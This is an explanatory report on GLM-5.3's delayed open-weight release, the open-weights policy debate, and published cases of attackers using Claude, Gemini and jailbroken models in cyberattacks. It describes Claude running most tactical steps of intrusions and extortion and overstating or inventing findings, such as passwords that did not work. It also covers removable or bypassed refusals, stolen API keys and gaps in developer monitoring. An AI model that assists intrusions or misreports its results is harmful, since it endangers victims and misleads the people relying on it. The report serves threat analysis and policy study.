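Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks because of the model's abilities. The company wrote that these could help defenders find and fix weaknesses earlier but "also create clear dual-use risks", as quoted in *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

Z.ai says in the model card that cyber capability developed faster than it expected. The gain was partly intended, since the company had trained the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai wanted a model that was better at finding flaws, and got one that was also much better at exploiting them. The two skills evidently developed together in training, which makes it hard to help defenders find flaws without also helping attackers exploit them.

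During the delay, selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings while Z.ai strengthened its safeguards. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai had systems to screen risky requests, monitored the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The company also said only verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions, through a "trusted access" programme.

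Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying an open release. He saw the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were managing the risks of open weights in a more sophisticated way.

Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. Screening and monitoring work only where Z.ai or another host runs the model, so they don't apply to private copies. The trained refusals come with the weights, but users can remove them. Critics quoted by Reuters said safeguards become harder to enforce once other people can download a model, alter it or combine it with other tools. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model.

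Later tests, including Irregular's, suggest that the refusals were weak even in the form Z.ai released. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past them in most of their simulated attacks, and concluded that the lax safeguards significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors. The delay may still have been useful, because partners could look for flaws before the public had the model. But two weeks is a short time to find serious flaws, fix them and distribute the patches.

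*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits. Z.ai saw an advantage in ending its restriction, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them.

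Z.ai supported this with services for defenders. OpenVuln scans collections of code for vulnerabilities, and the Open Source Shield programme audits selected open-source projects and gives their maintainers access to a model. However, Z.ai could have run these services on its own computers without releasing the weights, and so kept control of the model.

### The case for and against open weights

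AISI regards releasing the weights of a highly cyber-capable model as a persistent and irreversible risk. There is little doubt that the risk is irreversible, since released weights can be copied, but its size is less certain. Capability tests show that GLM-5.3 can build exploits, and safeguard tests show that it will, but neither measures how many additional attacks succeed because criminals have it.

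GLM-5.3 builds complete exploits. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be greater than the threat warrants, citing Kimi K3's failure to complete any exploit on ExploitBench. That was reasonable evidence in August, but it concerns a different model.

Supporters of open weights point to defenders who cannot get vetted access. Their best example is Hugging Face, which switched to GLM-5.2 when American models refused to help. The case also shows how quickly a competent organisation can switch after a refusal, and nothing in it suggests a competent attacker would find this harder.

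Z.ai also rates over 1,000 of the flaws its models have found as critical or high in severity, and some of the flaws were in the Linux kernel. Guillermo Rauch, head of the web hosting company Vercel, said his engineers had tested GLM-5.3 for finding bugs and expected its low cost to benefit defensive work. Both the count and his remark suggest that the models are useful, but neither shows how many systems the models have made safer.

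Restricted models can bring the same kind of benefit. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's members used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, so the number of flaws found is not an argument for releasing weights. The stronger argument is that release lets more people do the work. Anthropic already lets anyone search source code with Fable 5.1, so an open-weight model adds most on tasks that closed models refuse, such as testing whether an exploit works or retracing an intruder's steps. Those are also the tasks attackers most want help with.

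Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), thinks the clearest case for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, an argument that better evidence about hacking would not settle. The same article describes a public dispute between Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who wants the United States to develop more open models, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours caution. Each argues for a policy that would help his company, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

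A third view is that dangerous capabilities will spread, and that closed safeguards are valuable mainly because they give defenders time. AISI describes the lag between closed-weight and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed systems before attackers have similar ones without the same safeguards. Fasano and colleagues similarly defend the restricted release of Mythos Preview as a head start for trusted defenders. They also acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can benefit people who secure their own systems.

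There is fairly good evidence that this head start exists. Several evaluators have measured a lag of four to seven months, and Glasswing's members found many flaws during one such period. It is much less clear how well defenders used the time. Finding a flaw doesn't make anyone safer until someone writes a patch and the affected organisations install it, and a small company outside Glasswing benefits only from patches that others produce.

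The argument that safeguards give defenders time also becomes weaker if the lag before open-weight models catch up shrinks. A patch that takes four months to reach most users arrives three months before the open-weight model if the lag is seven months, but a month after it if the lag is three. Faster patching would help in either case, and unlike safeguards, it protects against attackers whichever model they use.

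### A rival's release in developers' safety frameworks

Some developers planned for a competitor like GLM-5.3 in their safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a dangerous capability requires. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

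Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision in its 2024 and 2025 versions. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate. Companies revise these policies often, so the 2025 wording is better evidence of their reasoning then than of their current commitments.

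Both provisions rely on marginal uplift. If attackers already have a free model that does the same work, strict safeguards on a second one inconvenience defenders and do little to stop attacks. But each company could lower its safeguards to match the competitor with the weakest safeguards, and every step would look harmless compared with the one before. A free model also justifies looser safeguards only up to its own level. GLM-5.3 could be a reason to let Claude give the public as much help as GLM-5.3 does, but not as much as Mythos 5 can.

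After GLM-5.3 came out, Anthropic did not generally relax its approach. It kept blocking the public from using its models to build exploits, and its November pause on releases was a step towards more caution.

### Government action since August

The US government's main measure excluded open-weight models. On 4 August, administration officials presented AI companies with a framework for testing powerful models before release. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that it covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking capability. Submitting a model was voluntary, though industry executives thought refusing was risky. 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, adds that the government might review open-weight models later if there was a breakthrough in their capabilities.

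By FAR.AI's reasoning, this is backwards, because the framework examines the models with the strongest safeguards and exempts those whose safeguards users can remove. The exemption probably made little difference in early August, when the leading American models were all closed. It would matter much more if an American company released an open-weight model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The framework does not apply to Chinese developers.

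The White House also left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security, according to Stan (2026) in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. As of mid-October, the administration had still not published the testing framework, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it remained unclear which models the framework covered.

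Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

Governments have so far done more to measure open-weight models than to restrict them. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, and Japan's AI safety institute followed on 30 October, as 日本時事新聞 reported. Open-weight models are easier to assess than closed ones because evaluators don't need the developer's permission. But both assessments came out after Z.ai had published the weights, which was too late to influence the release, though they could still warn defenders.

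## Which models appear in real attacks

Evidence of which models attackers use comes mostly from threat reports, in which AI developers and security companies describe misuse they have found. The cases from 2025 and 2026 that were published in the most detail involve Claude and Gemini. Anthropic and Google both publish long reports on misuse of their own models, so the level of detail doesn't show that attackers prefer those models or gain the most from them.

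### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a group that used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed that the attackers got into a handful of the targets. It attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025).

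Claude worked as an agent at every stage, from mapping the targets' systems to exploiting flaws and sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from finding a flaw to exploiting it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the number and timing of requests and the pattern of activity, which peaked at several operations per second. The estimate doesn't measure how much each part of the work mattered. Someone who spends ten minutes choosing a target or rejecting a false result may determine whether the attack succeeds. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, one tester did so by overruling the model.

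Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it presented public information as a discovery and reported passwords that did not work. The attackers lost time checking its results, and Anthropic considered this need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Claude's trained refusals did not prevent the campaign. Anthropic's monitoring eventually flagged the sustained activity, and over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it identified them and notified victims and the authorities. By then the attackers had stolen data, and there were signs that they had passed their access to other teams. Anthropic later improved its cyber classifiers. It could not see whether the group moved to another model, because it has records only of Claude's use.

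The attackers relied mainly on ordinary open-source security tools, so Claude seems to have given them speed and scale more than new techniques. A well-funded state group can do a lot without a language model. Nobody knows how many of the 30 targets this one would have attacked, or breached, without Claude, so the uplift can't be calculated from this campaign.

### What outside researchers questioned

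Critics objected first to the lack of technical evidence. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant complaining that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the traces of an attack (such as network addresses) that other defenders can look for in their own systems. Without them, outsiders could not easily check the account or find further victims.

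Others doubted that the attack was as autonomous as Anthropic suggested. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports both alarm and scepticism among experts. According to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, some thought that Anthropic had played down the human contribution, and some suspected that its claims were marketing. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want to shape regulation to their advantage. Meta had its own interest in the debate, because strict rules might have restricted the open-weight models it released.

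These criticisms weaken the claim about autonomy more than the claim that the attackers used Claude. Anthropic could see the requests, and its report includes unflattering details, such as the invented findings and the small number of successful intrusions. But the 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate of activity that only it could observe.

Anthropic's next major report, in September 2026, addressed part of the criticism. It included indicators of compromise, and security experts largely applauded it, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026).

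### Other attacks with Claude

Anthropic had described an extortion scheme in summer 2025 that a criminal directed much more closely than the operator directed the espionage campaign. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025), the criminal used Claude Code to automate nearly every part of the scheme. Claude helped choose which data to steal and used the victims' financial records to set ransom amounts.

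The table lists five operations from Anthropic's September 2026 report, with the espionage campaign for comparison. All six used Claude.

| Attackers | Main uses of Claude | Result | Use of other models or accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | Running intrusions | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Unknown |
| Russian espionage group | Phishing, maintaining malware, sorting stolen data | Over 20 targets, email taken from at least 8 organisations | None reported |
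| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group | Finding and using stolen credentials, bulk data theft | Several breaches, one affecting about 200 customers of a software company | Used a victim's Claude access |
| Chinese-speaking group in Hunan | Finding flaws, building exploits, reconnaissance | About 50 targets, at least 3 breached | None reported |
| Russian-speaking extortion group | Intrusions, attacks on AI companies | One AI company's credentials stolen, about 30 more companies attacked | Stole access to several developers' models |
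| One French-speaking hacktivist | Building exploits, intrusions, a search engine for stolen data | 42 targets, at least 14 breached | Compared findings from several models |

Anthropic detected these six operations and banned accounts, but in each one the attackers broke into at least one organisation before Anthropic stopped them. The safeguards may still have limited the damage. Anthropic does not report how many requests Claude refused.

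Some attackers switched accounts rather than models. Anthropic found that ShinyHunters affiliates spent about three weeks attacking others with an access key stolen from one victim, and the hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen keys. When a key is stolen, its owner pays for the attack and the activity looks like the owner's. Banning the account would also affect a legitimate customer first.

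Outside evidence supports at least one of these cases. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic published its account, Microsoft's threat researchers described the Russian group's method of reaching travellers through hotel Wi-Fi. However, the evidence for how much of the work Claude did still comes from Anthropic.

The hacktivist case is probably the best evidence of uplift in the report. One person hacked into at least 14 organisations and built a searchable collection of tens of millions of stolen records, work that Anthropic thinks would previously have required a team. But Anthropic does not establish what this person could have done without Claude. The Russian group is weaker evidence, because Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a state hacking group that was already highly capable.

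Anthropic found no cyber attacks that used Claude Fable or Mythos. All the cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Fable 5's stricter safeguards could explain its absence, but the public had access to Fable 5 for only about 65 days of the nine months that the report covers, and never had access to Mythos 5. Investigations also take time, so Anthropic might not have found misuse from August by September.

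The Russian-speaking extortion group tried more than a dozen ways to get a pre-release Claude model, and all of them failed. Some attackers evidently think a more capable model is worth considerable effort, even when they already have access to several others.

### Gemini and unidentified models

Some of Google's cases involve malware that calls a language model while it runs, which is mostly absent from Anthropic's cases. In November 2025, Google reported the first such programs it had seen, including PROMPTFLUX, which used Gemini to generate code. In February 2026, it described another, HONESTCUE, which also requested code from Gemini.

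The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives the most detail on PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program. PROMPTSPY sent a description of the phone's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which returned instructions on what to press next. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind the program and found no apps containing it in the official Google store. Google did not publish a victim count, so it is unclear whether PROMPTSPY succeeded outside testing.

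This attacker used one of Google's small, inexpensive models, probably because finding a button on a screen doesn't require a frontier model. A developer's most capable model is therefore not necessarily the one that helps attackers most.

State-sponsored groups used Gemini for more ordinary work. The Chinese group APT27 used it to develop software faster, and that software probably helped manage a network that hides where attacks come from. Another group used it to look for flaws in routers and file-transfer software. Google does not report that either use led to a successful intrusion.

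Sometimes investigators can tell that attackers used AI but not which model. Google found criminals preparing a large attack using a previously unknown flaw that let them bypass two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. The exploit contained unusually thorough explanatory notes and an invented severity score, so Google had high confidence that a language model had helped. Google did not think the model was Gemini, but could not identify which one the criminals had used. It worked with the software's maker to fix the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

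Even a developer's own logs may show only part of what a group uses, because they cover only requests to that developer's models. Google found one China-linked group pooling accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. A ban by one developer would barely interrupt such a group. If all three developers published the case, anyone simply counting reports would count the same operation three times, once for each model family.

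Later Google research describes attacks that were faster and more autonomous. In one campaign covered by ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, attackers used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords in under six hours. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a wider move from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent systems.

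### The market in "uncensored" chatbots

Criminals also sell one another chatbots that they advertise as having no safeguards. The best-known name is WormGPT, which first appeared on criminal forums in 2023 and was later reused by other sellers. In 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks found that some WormGPT variants ran on xAI's Grok and others on Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral.

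WormGPT is therefore not a model family, and two customers who bought it may have used quite different models. The choice of model also affects whether its developer can stop the seller. xAI can close the account of a seller who uses its service, but Mistral can't stop one who runs Mixtral privately.

The seller of another product, Xanthorox, claimed it was an independent model, but Google found that it relied on jailbroken commercial models and open-source software. Customers apparently gained convenient access to existing models, but no capability beyond what those models already had.

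Sellers also pass off other models as well-known ones. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole customers' login details, which the group resold. An attacker who bought this service might sincerely report using Claude, and a survey of criminals would then record the wrong model family.

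Capable open-weight models could replace some of these products. In June 2026, Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that users of Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. Roye Bass, a ransomware analyst at the security company Halcyon, said attackers could download the model and build their own tools instead of buying malicious chatbots or stolen access keys.

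The forum posts show interest but don't show that any attacks succeeded. They are also hard to reconcile with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests even with a public jailbreak. Forum users may have been boasting, or GLM-5.2 may have answered them because they didn't state a malicious purpose. Two months before the release of GLM-5.3, Baker himself said that many of the AI-generated exploits and malware found in real attacks were not very good, and that most attackers lacked the skill to use AI at a large scale.

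### Why the cases cannot rank model families

A developer can report only the misuse it detects. Anthropic and Google can monitor requests to their own models, Claude and Gemini. Google also learns about attacks that use other models because its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins for clients. When an attacker runs GLM-5.2 on a private computer, its developer, Z.ai, cannot see the requests, and investigators may find only the resulting code or messages.

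The following invented numbers show how far this can distort a count of cases.

| Invented model | Attackers using it | Share detected | Cases on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, closed-weight, closely monitored | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| B, closed-weight, loosely monitored | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| C, open-weight, run privately | 3,000 | 0% | 0 |

Model A has the most recorded cases even though it has the fewest attackers. A developer that improves its monitoring can make its model look more dangerous by catching more cases, even if the monitoring drives attackers away.

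Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel activity it found, not as typical misuse. Martin notes that the report gives no figures for the overall scale of misuse. OpenAI also publishes threat reports, but Martin finds that they lack the detailed campaign analysis and indicators of compromise that Anthropic's include. Anyone who counts only well-documented cases will therefore tend to find more for Claude than for GPT.

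Larger samples have the same problem. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards and investigators identified them. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic chose these from all the accounts it banned in that period because it had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. The sample probably overrepresents people who used Claude heavily before Anthropic caught them, and it contains no users of other models.

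Even a complete list of attacks would not measure uplift, because it would lack a baseline. Anthropic tries to assess uplift in its cases by looking at speed, scale and depth, but it has no comparable group of attackers working without AI. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told ITPro that one can now assume all threat actors use AI in some way. If that is right, a comparison group would be very hard to find.

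In published cases, attackers have used closed-weight models well below the frontier to carry out serious intrusions, despite the developers' safeguards. But these cases can't show that attackers use open-weight models less often.

### Vulnerability counts

National and global statistics are not limited to selected cases, but they rarely record which model anyone used. For example, Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports that the number of publicly recorded software vulnerabilities passed 100,000 for 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck, which made the count, believes researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI.

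Attackers are known to have exploited about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, or 1,363 of the 100,222 recorded by 13 November, according to VulnCheck figures cited in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Vulnerabilities found with AI do not seem to attract attackers more than others. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026 for 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with AI tools, or 1.3%.

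The Next Web reports that the number of published vulnerabilities grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of exploited ones grew by 10%. This is evidence against the prediction that attacks would increase in proportion to newly found flaws. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity concluded that AI-assisted discovery was "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

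However, even if the percentage of recorded flaws that are exploited stays at 1.4%, twice as many recorded flaws means twice as many exploited ones. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first six months, or about 83 a month. If its November total is comparable, attackers began exploiting another 868 in the next four and a half months, or about 190 a month. VulnCheck may not have used exactly the same definition for both totals, so this is only a rough sign that exploitation sped up.

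Google's narrower count also rose. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 vulnerabilities both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase from about 11 a month to about 18. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI to turn known flaws into working exploits than to discover new ones. VulnCheck's data fit this explanation, since the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. A surge of newly published flaws could also have shortened the median, even if attackers worked no faster.

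The percentage of published vulnerabilities that are exploited is a poor measure of attackers' success. The published total has grown partly because more organisations can now assign official identifiers to flaws, so Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of exploitation, deliberately does not calculate this percentage. If defenders record thousands of minor flaws that nobody would bother to attack, the percentage falls without making anyone safer.

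The totals also count flaws rather than attacks, so a flaw that lets criminals into one company counts the same as one that lets them into ten thousand. Many attacks don't need a new flaw. Most of the intrusions by the ShinyHunters affiliates began with stolen credentials, so VulnCheck's count would not include them, however much Claude had helped.
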